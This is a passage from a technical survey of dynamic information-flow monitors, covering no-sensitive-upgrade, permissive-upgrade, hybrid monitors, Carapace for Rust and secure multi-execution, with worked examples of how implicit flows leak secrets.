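
Both runs finish and return a result that has a public label and equals `x`, so anyone allowed to see public data learns the secret. Even termination-insensitive noninterference forbids this leak, because it does not depend on whether the program terminates. The monitor never stops a run because of an assignment, so a program can repeat this for each bit of a secret number and copy the whole number into public variables.

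This happens because the monitor changes a label only when an assignment runs. After the first conditional, `y` depends on `x` in both runs. If `y` is still true, `x` must be false. But when `x` is false, the program skips the assignment to `y` in that conditional, so `y` keeps the low label it got from `y := true`. The monitor then treats the test on `y` as a test on public data and gives `z` a low label too.

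Austin and Flanagan call `y` partially leaked, because it has a private label in one run and a public label in the other. They call `z` totally leaked, because it has a public label in both. The second conditional turns the partial leak into a total one, so the monitor has no reason to refuse to release the result in either run. If the function instead returned `y` straight after the first conditional, the result would have a private label whenever `x` was true, and the monitor could refuse to release it, though an observer could still learn something from the refusal. Denning describes a similar leak in a file system, where raising a file's label hides it from a user who could read it before, and the user can learn something from its disappearance.

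Fixed labels prevent this because they are the same in both runs. Here is the same function under the fixed-label monitor, for each choice of labels for `y` and `z`:

| Fixed labels | `x` = true | `x` = false |
|---|---|---|
| `y` low, `z` low | stops at `y := false` | returns false (L) |
| `y` low, `z` high | stops at `y := false` | returns false (H) |
| `y` high, `z` low | returns true (L) | stops at `z := false` |
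| `y` high, `z` high | returns true (H) | returns false (H) |

In every row, either the two runs produce the same public result or at least one does not finish. The proof for the fixed-label monitor fails at `if y` once labels can change, because the label of `y` then depends on the secret, so the test is high in one run and low in the other.

Hunt and Sands's static rules also handle the function correctly. They cover both branches, so `y` is high after the first conditional whatever the value of `x`, and `z` is high after the second.

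### An old example

The trick is older than JavaScript. Denning gave a version of it in her 1976 paper, crediting it to Fenton's *Memoryless Subsystems* (1974):

```
b := false; c := false;
if not a then c := true;
if not c then b := true
```

Here `a` is the secret, `c` corresponds to `y`, and `b` corresponds to `z`, with true and false exchanged. Denning traced the program for both values of `a`, found that `b` ended up equal to `a` but with the lowest label, and attributed this to the assignments that did not run. Russo and Sabelfeld later used a version with numbers and noted that similar examples had appeared several times in between.

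Denning found the same flaw in two designs that were more cautious about labels: ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system with military security levels, and the Privacy Restriction Processor, from Rotenberg's 1974 MIT thesis. Both gave each running process a label that could only rise. In Rotenberg's design, this label was the join of the labels of all the data the process had read, whether or not the process had branched on that data.

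To defeat both, Denning put the two conditionals in separate processes that share `c`, and ran one after the other. If `a` is true, the first process skips its assignment, which leaves `c` false with a low label. The second process starts with a low label, reads the low `c`, and sets `b` to true with a low label. If `a` is false, the first process makes `c` true and high, so the second process skips its assignment and `b` stays false and low. The first process acquires a high label by reading `a`, but that label disappears when the process ends, and a skipped assignment does not pass it to `c`.

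Denning had the compiler insert an instruction that raises the label of `c` after the conditional, whether or not the assignment ran. Later remedies restrict the run that makes the assignment, or run the program more than once.

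## Two rules for changing labels safely

The function that copied `x` into `z` leaks because the label of `y` after `if x then y := false` depends on the secret. Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, a monitor prevents this by stopping the run that makes the assignment. A later rule, permissive-upgrade, lets that run continue but restricts what it may do with `y`.

### No-sensitive-upgrade

Zdancewic proposed the rule in his 2002 dissertation, and Austin and Flanagan later gave it its name. Before an assignment `x := e`, the monitor checks that

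$$pc \sqsubseteq \text{label}(x)$$

where label(*x*) is the label that `x` has at that moment. If the check succeeds, the assignment goes ahead and `x` takes the new label label(*e*) ⊔ pc. If it fails, the monitor stops the run.

The fixed-label monitor also required the label of `e` to be no higher than the label of `x`. Without that requirement, `public := secret` never stops a run when the pc is low. The assignment makes `public` high, and the monitor can block its release later. Labels can also fall. The fixed-label monitor always stopped `secret := 1; if secret then public := 1`, but the program now finishes because the first assignment makes `secret` low.

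In the copying function, `y` is low when the program reaches `if x then y := false`. If `x` is true, the pc inside the conditional is high, the check fails and the run stops. If `x` is false, the program skips the assignment and returns false with a low label, as before. Only one of the two runs now returns a result, so the function no longer gives an observer two public results to compare. (The stop itself can still give something away, as it could with fixed labels.)

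The soundness proof needs a stricter definition of when two memories are equivalent. Every variable must either be low in both memories with the same value or be high in both. If a variable is low in one and high in the other, the memories are not equivalent.

Suppose two runs start from memories that look alike and take different branches at a high test. Inside the branches the pc is high, so the monitor allows assignments only to variables that are already high. These variables stay high because their new labels include the pc. Neither run can therefore change a low variable, raise its label, or lower a high variable's label to low. If both runs finish the conditional, their memories still look alike. The next test is then either high in both runs or low in both, which was not guaranteed when the monitor simply updated labels. The rest of the argument is the same as for fixed labels and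 again proves termination-insensitive noninterference, for any lattice of labels.

### The cost of tracking and the cost of stopping

Labelling every value slows a program down. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, combined no-sensitive-upgrade with sparse labelling, which leaves most labels out. The monitor treats a value without an explicit label as if it were labelled with the current pc. It writes a label only when a value moves from one security domain to another, for example when a web page receives data from another site, so a script working on its own site's data computes with plain values.

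Small benchmark programs ran 30% to 50% faster with sparse labels than with a label on every value. *JavaScript Security*, a set of slides Eich presented as chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, gives relative running times for the same project. A program that takes 1 second without labels takes 1.2 seconds with sparse labels and 1.7 seconds with a label on every value. These figures come from small research implementations, not from a browser.

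The slides also ask whether stopping the program is usable at all. There is reason to doubt it, since the rule stops programs that reveal nothing. Austin and Flanagan give this one, where `x` is secret:

```
y := false; if x then y := true; return true
```

The result is always true, and nothing ever reads `y` after the conditional. The monitor still stops the run when `x` is true.

A compiler could delete an assignment that nothing reads, but it can't always tell whether the variable will be read. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a program assigns to `x` under a secret condition and then calls either `f` or `g`, depending on a public variable. Only `g` might read `x`. The compiler has to keep the assignment in case the program calls `g`, and no-sensitive-upgrade then stops runs that would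 have called `f` without reading `x`. Bichhawat and colleagues also found, when they added a monitor to a browser engine, that compilers create useless assignments themselves.

Programmers can avoid a stop by raising a variable's label in advance. In Eich's version, the script calls `upgrade(y)` before `if x`, while the pc is still low. Both runs then enter the conditional with `y` high, and the assignment passes the check. In the copying function, however, the test on `y` is now high in both runs, so the monitor stops the program later, at `z := false`, when `x` is false. The programmer has to upgrade `z` as well, and the function then returns a high result for either value of `x`. This method requires knowing, before each secret branch, which low variables the branch might change.

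### Permissive-upgrade

A partially leaked variable does no harm until the program uses it in certain ways. Austin and Flanagan therefore proposed to allow the assignment and record what happened. Their monitor gives the variable a third label, P, for "partially leaked". An assignment `x := e` now never stops because of the pc, and the new label of `x` depends on the pc and on the old label:

| pc | Old label of `x` | New label of `x` |
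|---|---|---|
| L | any | label(*e*) |
| H | H | label(*e*) ⊔ H |
| H | L | P |
| H | P | P |

No-sensitive-upgrade would stop the run in the third row. In the original version of permissive-upgrade, joining P with any label gives P, so a value computed from partially leaked data is partially leaked too. This puts P above H in the ordering, but P means that the monitor can't determine what label the variable would have had if the secret had been different, not that the variable is "more secret than high".

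To make up for allowing the assignment, the monitor stops any run that branches on a value labelled P. Here is the copying function under both rules:

| Step | `x` = false, either rule | `x` = true, no-sensitive-upgrade | `x` = true, permissive-upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y := true; z := true` | `y` = true (L), `z` = true (L) | the same | the same |
| `if x then y := false` | skipped: `y` = true (L) | stops | `y` = false (P) |
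| `if y then z := false` | `z` = false (L) | | stops, because `y` is P |
| `return z` | false (L) | | |

For this function the new rule only delays the stop. It makes a real difference when the program overwrites `y` before using it:

```
y := true;
if x then y := false;
y := true;
return y
```

| Step | `x` = false, either rule | `x` = true, no-sensitive-upgrade | `x` = true, permissive-upgrade |
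|---|---|---|---|
| `y := true` | `y` = true (L) | `y` = true (L) | `y` = true (L) |
| `if x then y := false` | skipped: `y` = true (L) | stops | `y` = false (P) |
| `y := true` | `y` = true (L) | | `y` = true (L) |
| `return y` | true (L) | | true (L) |

The last assignment runs with a low pc, so it happens whatever the value of `x`. It gives `y` the same value and label in both runs, so the monitor can safely drop the P.

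Austin and Flanagan prove that every run that finishes under no-sensitive-upgrade also finishes under permissive-upgrade, with the same result and no P labels. Switching a monitor to the newer rule therefore has no disadvantage except the extra bookkeeping.

The monitor must also forbid some uses of a P value other than branching. A program can leak a secret by calling a function that it chose under a secret condition, or by assigning through a pointer (a variable that holds the location of another variable) whose target it chose that way. Suppose that `y` and `z` are both true and low, and that `w` points to `z` if the secret `x` is true and to `y` otherwise. The program sets the variable that `w` points to to false, then returns `y`. The result equals `x`. The pc is low at that assignment, so checking the pc would not catch the leak. The monitor has to check the label of `w` and stop because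 `w` is partially leaked. Copying a P value into another variable is harmless, since the copy is also labeled P.

The ban on branching is sometimes stricter than it needs to be. Bichhawat (2017), in *Practical Dynamic Information Flow Control*, gives this program, where `x` is high and the other variables are low:

```
y := false;
if not x then y := true;
z := y or x;
if not z then w := true
```

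If `x` is false, `y` becomes P, and so does `z` under the original rule. The monitor then stops the program at the test on `z`. But `z` is computed from `x`, which is high in every run, so `z` would also be high in every run, and there would be no difference in its label to exploit. Bichhawat changes one entry in the table of joins, so that H ⊔ P is H instead of P, and proves that the monitor remains sound. With this change, the program above finishes.

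### Why permissive-upgrade is sound

The proof has to compare a variable labelled P in one run with the same variable in another run, where it might have any label and any value. Austin and Flanagan therefore define two memories as compatible if each variable is low in both with the same value, high in both, or P in at least one.

If two runs with compatible memories both get past a test, the test was not P in either run, because the monitor stops any run that branches on a P value. The test is therefore either low with the same value in both runs, or high in both. If it is low, both runs take the same branch. If it is high, they may take different branches, but both execute them with a high pc. As the table shows, a variable then keeps its value and label, stays high, possibly with a new value, or becomes P. The memories stay compatible under any of these changes.

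Compatibility between memories isn't transitive, so a proof step that is routine with ordinary labels fails here. A low true is compatible with a P-labelled false, which is compatible with a low false, but an observer could tell the low true from the low false. Austin and Flanagan avoid this problem with a one-way relation, which they call evolution, for the changes that code under a high pc can make. If memory A is compatible with B, and B evolves into C, then A is compatible with C. They apply this property once for each run.

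This also explains the last row of the table of labels, where a P variable stays P after an assignment under a high pc. If the assignment could change P to H, a second assignment in the branch that caused the partial leak could remove the label that marks it. The variable would then be high in that run but still low in the run that skipped the branch, and the monitor would allow both runs to branch on it.

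### Upgrade annotations

A programmer can prevent the remaining stops with an upgrade annotation. The expression `<H>y` has the value of `y` and the label H, whether `y` was low, high or partially leaked. In the copying function, the annotation belongs in the second test:

```
if <H>y then z := false
```

The test is now high in both runs. If `x` is true, `y` is false, so the program skips the assignment and returns true with the label L. If `x` is false, the assignment runs under a high pc and the function returns false with the label P. Both runs finish, and the monitor can withhold the P result from the public. (With `return <H>z` at the end, it would withhold the result in both cases, so a missing result would reveal nothing.)

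The annotation must go where both runs will reach it, after the secret branch and at or before the use of `y` that would stop the run. Inside the branch it would have no effect, because `y` keeps the label P there whatever the program assigns to it. This is more convenient than no-sensitive-upgrade, which needs an `upgrade(y)` call before the branch, so the programmer has to predict which variables the branch might change. Here, the monitor has already labeled `y` as partially leaked by the time the program is about to test it.

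Because the monitor has this information, it can also insert the annotation itself. Austin and Flanagan describe a learning mode for this. When the monitor is about to stop a run at a forbidden use of a P value, it records an annotation there and continues as if the annotation had already been in the program. They imagine releasing a web application in this mode and collecting annotations from its users' runs. A program has only finitely many places for an annotation, so the set must eventually stop growing. The developers would then release the annotated program under the ordinary permissive-upgrade rule. Testers could also collect annotations before the first release.

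Until then, the program can leak everything it leaked under the naive monitor. Consider two runs of the copying function in learning mode, both before the monitor has recorded any annotation:

- With `x` false, `y` is low at the second test. The monitor has no reason to add an annotation, and the function returns false with a low label.
- With `x` true, `y` is P at the second test. The monitor records an annotation and treats the test as high. The test fails, so the program skips `z := false` and returns true with a low label.

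Both results are public and equal to the secret. The annotation came too late to protect the run that produced it, and it could not change a run that had already finished. Austin and Flanagan's theorem for the learning mode therefore covers only pairs of runs in which the monitor adds no new annotation. The monitor could withhold the result of any run in which it adds one, but then it would be no more permissive than the ordinary rule.

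After the second release, a rare input may still lead to a place that no earlier run had annotated. The monitor then stops the run, so missing annotations make the program fail for some users but don't make the monitor unsound. Austin and Flanagan also prove that annotations affect only the labels in a program's result and never the values. Adding one therefore can't introduce an ordinary bug, but it can make a result private that the program needs to publish. They left the question of how well the method scales to large web applications for later work.

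### More than two labels

No-sensitive-upgrade needs no change for a larger lattice, because it only checks whether the pc may flow to the variable's label. Permissive-upgrade has to record what "partially leaked" means when a variable could have any of many labels in another run. Buiras, Stefan and Russo noted in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2014) that it was not obvious how to generalize permissive-upgrade. They instead made label changes safe by giving each label a label of its own.

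Austin and Flanagan suggested handling sets of categories by having the monitor keep a separate L, H or P for each category. A value can then be partially leaked with respect to medical data and public with respect to financial data. Each category behaves like the two-label system, so the proof for that system still applies.

Bichhawat and colleagues wanted a rule that works for every lattice. They give each label *A* a starred version *A*\*, meaning "partially leaked *A*". If a variable is labelled *A*\* in one run, any unstarred label it has in another run is at least as high as *A*. When there are only two labels, L\* is the same as the earlier label P.

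Suppose that `x` has the label *A* or *A*\*, that *m* is the label of `e`, and that ⊓ stands for the greatest lower bound of two labels. The assignment `x := e` then gives `x` this label:

$$
\begin{cases}
pc \sqcup m & \text{if } pc \sqsubseteq A\\
\big((pc \sqcup m) \sqcap A\big)^{*} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

In the first case, the pc is no higher than any label the variable could have in another run, so overwriting the variable is safe and removes any existing star (unless `e` itself has a starred label). In the second case, the assignment may create a partial leak, so the variable gets a star. As before, the monitor stops a run that branches on a starred value.

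It seems more natural to use *A*\* in the second case, keeping the old label and adding a star. This works for two labels, but Bichhawat and colleagues found a program that leaks under it, using a lattice of seven labels. A smaller program with two categories has the same flaw:

```
1  if not paid then t := false
2  if ill then t := true
3  if not paid then t := false
4  if t then out := true
```

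Here `paid` has the label {fin}, and `ill` is true and has the label {med}. `t` starts with the label {med, fin}, and `out` starts as false with the label {med}. A doctor who may see medical but not financial data can read `out`.

| Line | `paid` = true, either version | `paid` = false, with *A*\* | `paid` = false, with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | skipped: `t` stays {med, fin} | `t` = false ({fin}) | `t` = false ({fin}) |
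| 2 | `t` = true ({med}) | `t` = true ({fin}\*) | `t` = true (∅\*) |
| 3 | skipped | `t` = false ({fin}) | `t` = false (∅\*) |
| 4 | `out` = true ({med}) | skipped: `out` = false ({med}) | stops |

With *A*\*, both runs finish and `out` equals `paid`, so the doctor learns whether the patient has paid. The mistake is at line 2. The label {fin}\* is supposed to mean that `t`'s label is at least {fin} in every other run, but in the run where `paid` is true, line 2 has just lowered it to {med}. At line 3 the pc is {fin}, which therefore seems low enough to overwrite `t` safely, so the monitor removes the star and allows the test at line 4.

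The correct rule takes the greatest lower bound of {med} and {fin}, which is the empty set, ∅. The promise is then true, since every label is at least as high as ∅. The pc at line 3 is not low enough to remove the star, so the monitor stops the run at line 4.

The soundness proof follows the one for two labels, but it needs a finer definition of when two memories look alike. The induction fails if a starred value is treated as compatible with everything. Bichhawat and colleagues found the right conditions from examples, by charting the pairs of labels that one variable can have at the same point in two runs. For instance, if the variable has a starred label *A*\* in one run and an unstarred label *B* in the other, its values are compatible only if *B* is hidden from the observer or *A* ⊑ *B*.

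When labels are sets of categories, a monitor can star the whole label or mark each category separately. Bichhawat and colleagues at first found that each method stops some programs that the other lets finish. After changing H ⊔ P to H, Bichhawat could find only programs that finish with separate marks and stop with stars. Separate marks can record that a value is partially leaked in one category, while a star applies to the whole label. Bichhawat could not tell whether the improved join has a counterpart for arbitrary lattices.

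## What a runtime monitor cannot accept, and how static analysis helps it

No-sensitive-upgrade and permissive-upgrade both stop some harmless programs. In 2010, Russo and Sabelfeld proved that any monitor that lets labels change and examines only the code that runs must either miss some leaks or interfere with some program that Hunt and Sands's flow-sensitive type system accepts.

### The theorem

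Russo and Sabelfeld call a monitor purely dynamic if it meets two conditions:

- **No looking ahead.** The monitor treats a command in the same way whatever commands come after it. It also can't skip or rewrite later commands in advance.
- **No looking aside.** When a run takes one branch of a conditional, the monitor ends up in the same state whatever code the other branch contains. The same applies to the body of a loop that the run doesn't enter.

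They also ask that the monitor be sound, in the termination-insensitive sense used earlier for programs that print. It should be at least as permissive as the type system too, so monitoring must not change what any program accepted by the type system does.

The theorem rules out a monitor with all four properties, but three are easy to achieve. A purely dynamic monitor can be sound by stopping every program immediately, or permissive by never intervening.

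The proof works on the function from the earlier sections, with a public output in place of `return`. As before, `x` is secret.

```
1  y := true; z := true;
2  if x then y := false;
3  if y then z := false;
4  output z
```

The program prints the value of `x`. The type system rejects it, because `z` ends up high. Suppose that some monitor is purely dynamic and permissive. For each value of `x`, take the branch that the run skips and replace its contents with `skip`, a command that does nothing:

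| | `x` = false | `x` = true |
|---|---|---|
| Code the run skips | `y := false` on line 2 | `z := false` on line 3 |
| Altered line | `if x then skip` | `if y then skip` |
| Labels at line 4 in the altered program | `y` L, `z` L | `y` H, `z` L |
| Type system's verdict on the altered program | accepts | accepts |
| Output for this value of `x` | false | true |

The type system accepts both altered programs, so the monitor has to let each of them print its output. When `x` has the value in an altered program's column, that program differs from the original only in code that the run skips. A monitor that doesn't examine skipped code can't distinguish the two. It therefore lets the original program print false when `x` is false and true when `x` is true, so the monitor is unsound because the output reveals `x`.

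The ban on looking ahead is needed when `x` is true, because the altered code is then on line 3 and must not change how the monitor treats lines 1 and 2.

Russo and Sabelfeld's version uses numbers and prints the opposite of the secret, but the steps are the same. A richer programming language doesn't help the monitor, since it still contains this program. The result also doesn't depend on ignoring termination, since none of these programs has a loop. Russo and Sabelfeld note that the theorem also holds for the stricter property that covers leaks through termination.

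Each of the earlier monitors with changing labels lacks one of the four properties. The naive monitor lacks soundness, and the two upgrade rules lack permissiveness. When `x` is true, no-sensitive-upgrade stops the altered program at `y := false`, and permissive-upgrade stops it at the test on `y`, even though the result of that test no longer affects what the program does. Sabelfeld and Russo had already proved that there is no such conflict when labels are fixed.

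The theorem also led to the discovery of a mistake in older work. In 1995, Ørbæk defined the flow of untrusted data by attaching labels to values as a program runs. The labels could change, and the definition did not take skipped code into account. The theorem implies that such a definition must be either too strict or unsound, so Russo and Sabelfeld looked for a counterexample. They found a program in which an attacker's value decides whether a variable is overwritten, yet the variable still counts as trusted at the end.

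### Programs that only the monitor accepts

It would be wrong to conclude that type systems are simply more permissive than monitors. Russo and Sabelfeld give this program, in which only `secret` is high at the start:

```
y := 0; x := 0;
while y < 10 do
    output x;
    if y = 5 then (x := secret; y := 10);
    y := y + 1; x := x + 1
```

The program prints the numbers from 0 to 5. (The paper says 0 to 4, but the sixth pass prints 5 before it overwrites `x`.) On that pass `x` receives the secret and `y` becomes 10, so the loop ends before the program prints `x` again. The type system rejects the program because it doesn't track the value of `y` and must assume that the secret could reach `output x` on a later pass. A monitor allows the whole run, even under no-sensitive-upgrade, because `x` is low every time the program prints it.

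Every instruction in this program runs at least once, so the advantage isn't limited to dead code. A programmer could move the two assignments out of the loop to satisfy the type system, but Russo and Sabelfeld doubt that a tool could do this automatically without a much more sophisticated analysis.

So the type system and a sound, purely dynamic monitor each accept some programs that the other does not. Russo and Sabelfeld left open how many programs of either kind people write. One counterexample is enough to prove the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to think that such programs are common.

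### Looking at the branch that does not run

A monitor can escape the theorem by statically analyzing the branches that a run does not take. Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues presented such a hybrid monitor in *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring* (2006), four years before the theorem explained the need for one. They believed it was the first monitor for noninterference with a proof of soundness.

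The monitor keeps a set of the variables that may depend on a secret. (Being in the set amounts to having the label H.) It also keeps a stack with one entry for each conditional or loop the run is inside, recording whether the condition depended on a secret. It updates the set as follows:

1. When the program assigns to a variable, the monitor adds the variable to the set if the assigned expression uses a variable in the set, or if any condition on the stack is secret. Otherwise it removes the variable.
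2. When the program finishes the branch it took, the monitor checks the stack again. If any condition there is secret, it adds every variable that the other branch could have assigned.
3. The monitor then removes the entry for that conditional from the stack.

The second step is the static analysis. In Le Guernic and colleagues' small language, it only has to collect the variables assigned in the skipped code, including inside nested conditionals and loops.

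Here is the copying program under this monitor:

| Line | Set when `x` = false | Set when `x` = true |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {`x`} | {`x`} |
| 1 | {`x`} | {`x`} |
| 2 | assignment skipped, analysis adds `y`: {`x`, `y`} | assignment runs under a secret condition: {`x`, `y`} |
| 3 | assignment runs under a secret condition: {`x`, `y`, `z`} | assignment skipped, analysis adds `z`: {`x`, `y`, `z`} |
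| 4 | prints a default value | prints a default value |

The variable `z` still holds false in one run and true in the other. But the set is the same in both runs after every line, so the monitor withholds `z` both times. The soundness proof generalises this by showing that, at corresponding points in two runs, the monitors are in the same state and all variables outside the set have the same values.

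The hybrid monitor also lets the two altered programs print their real outputs. When the unexecuted code is `skip`, the analysis finds no assignments and adds nothing to the set. A purely dynamic monitor couldn't detect whether the unexecuted code contained assignments.

The instruction that Denning's compiler inserted after a conditional did much the same job. The method extends easily to larger lattices. According to Russo and Sabelfeld, the monitor only has to join the condition's label to the label of each variable that either branch could assign. For instance, when `if ill then t := true` skips the assignment, `t` still gains the category {med}. Starred labels are unnecessary because the label is updated whether or not the assignment runs.

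Russo and Sabelfeld prove that their version of the hybrid monitor never interferes with a program that the flow-sensitive type system accepts. It also accepts runs that the type system rules out. Take this program, where only `h` is secret:

```
if a then b := h else b := 0;
output b
```

The type system gives `b` a high label because one branch copies `h` into it. When `a` is false, the program runs `b := 0` under a public condition, and the monitor lets it print 0. The monitor doesn't need to analyse the other branch because `a` is public, so any run with the same public inputs would also skip it.

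When a branch depends on a secret, though, the hybrid monitor is as conservative as the type system. In `y := true; if x then y := false; output y`, where `x` is secret, no-sensitive-upgrade lets the program print true when `x` is false and stops it only when `x` is true. The hybrid monitor withholds `y` in both cases. If `x` is rarely true, users would see the hybrid monitor interfere far more often than no-sensitive-upgrade, but its interference would reveal nothing about `x`.

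A monitor can also apply a different policy on each run. Le Guernic and colleagues give the example of the Unix command `more`, which shows a file one block at a time. If each block has its own label, the monitor can display the blocks that the current user may see and print a default message in place of the others. A static check made in advance would have to cover every possible file and user.

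### Stopping, suppressing or rewriting an output

In these hybrid monitors, assignments always go ahead and the monitor intervenes only at public outputs. Le Guernic and colleagues illustrate their rules with this program, where `h` is secret and true, and `l` is public and equal to 22:

```
x := l + 3;
if x > 10 then
    y := h;
    output x;
    output y;
    if h then (z := 0; output x) else x := 1
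```

The first output prints 25. At `output y`, the monitor prints a default value, because `y` contains the secret. At the second `output x`, it prints nothing. `x` is still public, but the program reaches this output only when `h` is true, so printing anything, even a default value, would reveal `h`.

Russo and Sabelfeld put these choices into a general framework that separates the tracking of labels from the monitor's reaction to an unsafe output. The basic reactions are to stop the program, to suppress the output, or to rewrite it by substituting a default value:

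| Reaction | Secret value, outside any secret conditional | Any public output inside a secret conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | stops the run | stops the run |
| Suppress | prints nothing | prints nothing |
| Rewrite | prints the default | stops the run |
| Rewrite or suppress (Le Guernic and colleagues) | prints the default | prints nothing |

They give one soundness proof that covers all of these. For Le Guernic and colleagues' monitor, their proof guarantees more than the original, which applied only to runs that finish and so did not cover programs that print a secret and then hang.

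All four reactions satisfy the same theorem, but some reveal more than others. Outside a secret conditional, two runs with the same public inputs have the same labels, so the monitor reacts the same way in both, and even stopping the run reveals nothing. Inside a secret conditional, an observer can learn from a stop which branch the program took, as with the purely dynamic monitors. Le Guernic and colleagues make this objection to an earlier tool that stopped the program whenever it detected a potential leak. Suppression avoids the problem because the program prints nothing in either branch and carries on afterwards. But the program then behaves as though the output had succeeded, which could be worse than a crash if a later step relies on someone having received it.

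### When the skipped code is hard to analyse

Step 2 requires the monitor to have the code of the skipped branch and to work out what that code could change. Real languages make this much harder than collecting the left-hand sides of assignments. Here are three conditionals on a secret `x`:

```
if x then w.flag := 1
if x then handler()
if x then eval(s)
```

The first changes a field of whatever object `w` refers to, and the program may reach the same object under other names (aliasing). The second calls a function that the program may have chosen while running. The third treats the string `s` as code, and the program may have only just assembled it. The monitor becomes unsound if the analysis misses anything that the skipped code could change, but including everything that might conceivably change makes the monitor withhold harmless outputs, which is what static checkers were already criticised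 for.

JavaScript has all of these features. Bichhawat lists `eval`, dynamic typing and the rules for looking up variables and object properties among the reasons that sound static analysis of JavaScript is difficult. Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages* (2009), respond by combining a monitor with static analysis of new code as it appears during the run. Their example is a web page that fetches new map-drawing code whenever the user moves the map. Users then have to wait for the analysis, and Russo and Sabelfeld point out that it often adds more overhead than light monitoring.

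Even for ordinary compiled programs, the source code of libraries may be unavailable. *Modular Information Flow through Ownership* addresses this for Rust by using the language's ownership types, which restrict how a function may modify the data it receives. Its tool, Flowistry, analyses a call using only the function's type signature. On large Rust codebases, this found the same flows as a whole-program analysis in 94% of cases.

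Concurrency adds another difficulty. If a monitor raises labels at the end of a conditional, another thread may already have read the variable. Le Guernic extended his monitor to concurrent programs in *Automaton-based Confidentiality Monitoring of Concurrent Programs* (2007). Askarov, Chong and Mantel (2015) combine local monitors with a global one that runs only when threads synchronise, so it doesn't slow down threads working independently.

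### Static and dynamic labels in Rust

Another way to combine static and dynamic methods is to have the compiler control what code may do under a secret condition while the running program tracks labels that aren't known at compile time. *Carapace* (Beardsley, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this for Rust. It extends the approach of Cocoon, the library that confines operations on secrets to marked blocks, by adding integrity labels and run-time labels to Cocoon's static secrecy labels.

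The documentation of PLaSSticity's *Carapace*, the public version of the code, describes a type `SecureValue<T, L1, L2, D1, D2>`. `T` is the data's ordinary type, `L1` and `L2` are its static secrecy and integrity labels, and `D1` and `D2` hold the corresponding dynamic labels. A programmer who doesn't need a dynamic label can leave its slot empty, and the compiler then checks that part of the policy on its own.

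A program can open a `SecureValue` only inside a secure block, which specifies the labels of its result. The compiler checks that no branch of the block has forbidden side effects. The first conditional of the copying program would become a secure block that returns either false or true, and `y` would be the result. `y` would get the block's labels whichever value the block returned, so Carapace does not need to analyse the skipped branch during the run.

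Beardsley and colleagues added Carapace to three existing programs: Avail, which finds free times across an Outlook and a Gmail calendar; Mk48.io, an online ship-combat game; and the browser engine Servo. They report that the programs needed relatively few changes and that the run-time overhead was negligible in most cases. They also claim that Carapace is the first system to combine static and dynamic information-flow control in an off-the-shelf language with an unmodified compiler.

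Code must still be analysable, but programmers meet this requirement before the program runs. Types in a secure block must be explicitly approved as free of hidden side effects, which for Avail meant modifying Chrono, the date library it depends on. Carapace doesn't cover side channels such as timing, and it doesn't connect its labels to the operating system, so its protection ends when data leaves the Rust program.

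## Running the program once for each observer

A hybrid monitor analyses the branch that a run skips and works out what that branch could have changed. A more direct method is to run the program again with a different secret and see what it does. Devriese and Piessens built an enforcement mechanism on this idea in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010). The mechanism runs one copy of the program for each label and gives each copy only the inputs that its label may see.

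Inside a copy the program runs as usual, with no labels on its variables and no pc. Only input and output follow special rules. Every channel has a fixed label, and a copy with the label ℓ treats the channel as follows:

| Operation | Label of the channel | What the copy does |
|---|---|---|
| read | ℓ | reads the next value |
| read | lower than ℓ | reuses the value that the lower copy read, waiting for it if necessary |
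| read | any other | takes a fixed default value |
| write | ℓ | writes the value |
| write | any other | skips the output and carries on |

Here is the copying function from the earlier sections again, now with a secret input and two outputs:

```
1  input x from secret_in;
2  y := true; z := true;
3  if x then y := false;
4  if y then z := false;
5  output z to public_out;
6  output z to secret_out
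```

Let the default value be false. The low copy then does the same thing whatever the secret is:

| | Low copy, either secret | High copy, secret = false | High copy, secret = true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` after line 1 | false (default) | false | true |
| `y` after line 3 | true | true | false |
| `z` after line 4 | false | false | true |
| Line 5 | prints false | skips | skips |
| Line 6 | skips | prints false | prints true |

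The public channel receives false in both cases, and the secret channel receives the real value of `x`. With true as the default, the public channel would always receive true. Either default is safe because it doesn't depend on the secret. Le Guernic and colleagues' hybrid monitor also prints a default here, but it substitutes the default at the output. Secure multi-execution substitutes it at the input and the program computes the rest, so the public sees a result that the program produces for some value of `x`.

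### Security and transparency

The public output can't depend on the secret, because only the low copy writes to public channels and that copy never receives the secret. This argument doesn't depend on branches or skipped assignments, so it also covers programs that assemble code with `eval` or refer to one object by several names. Devriese and Piessens could add the mechanism to Mozilla's SpiderMonkey JavaScript engine by changing its input and output functions rather than its internals.

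Their formal proof compares two executions of the whole system whose inputs agree up to some label ℓ. A step by a copy at ℓ or below uses only data on which the two executions agree, so they still agree afterwards. A step by any other copy changes nothing that an observer at ℓ can see. The proof assumes a scheduler that always runs the lowest unfinished copy, so a low copy never waits for a high one, and the theorem also covers the timing of public outputs.

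Security alone is easy to achieve, since a mechanism that prints nothing is secure. The harder requirement is transparency: a program that was already secure must behave as it did before. Secure multi-execution achieves this because the public outputs of a noninterfering program are the same for every secret, including the default. The low copy therefore prints what the original program would have printed. The high copy receives all the real inputs, so its secret outputs are right too. Take this program:

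```
if secret then public := 1 else public := 1;
output public
```

The flow-sensitive type system rejects it, and all the sound monitors in the earlier sections interfere with it. Under secure multi-execution it prints 1.

Secure multi-execution doesn't conflict with the proof that no procedure can decide whether a program is secure, because it doesn't depend on that decision. It treats all programs alike and changes the behavior of only the insecure ones. Russo and Sabelfeld's theorem about purely dynamic monitors doesn't apply either, because the low copy can execute code that the real run skips. When `x` is true, the real run skips `z := false`, but the low copy has `x` = false and executes it.

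Devriese and Piessens prove transparency for runs that finish, provided that secrets don't affect whether the program finishes. They give an example that breaks this condition. With 0 as the default value, it amounts to this:

```
input x from secret_in;
if x = 0 then (while true do skip);
input x from public_in
```

If the secret is 5, the original program finishes. Under secure multi-execution, the low copy has `x` = 0 and loops forever, so it never reads `public_in`. The high copy then waits forever for a value to reuse.

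### Two versions of a value

Secure multi-execution repeats the whole program even if only a few lines touch the secret. Austin and Flanagan, in *Multiple Facets for Dynamic Information Flow* (2012), keep a single run and duplicate values instead. They write a faceted value as

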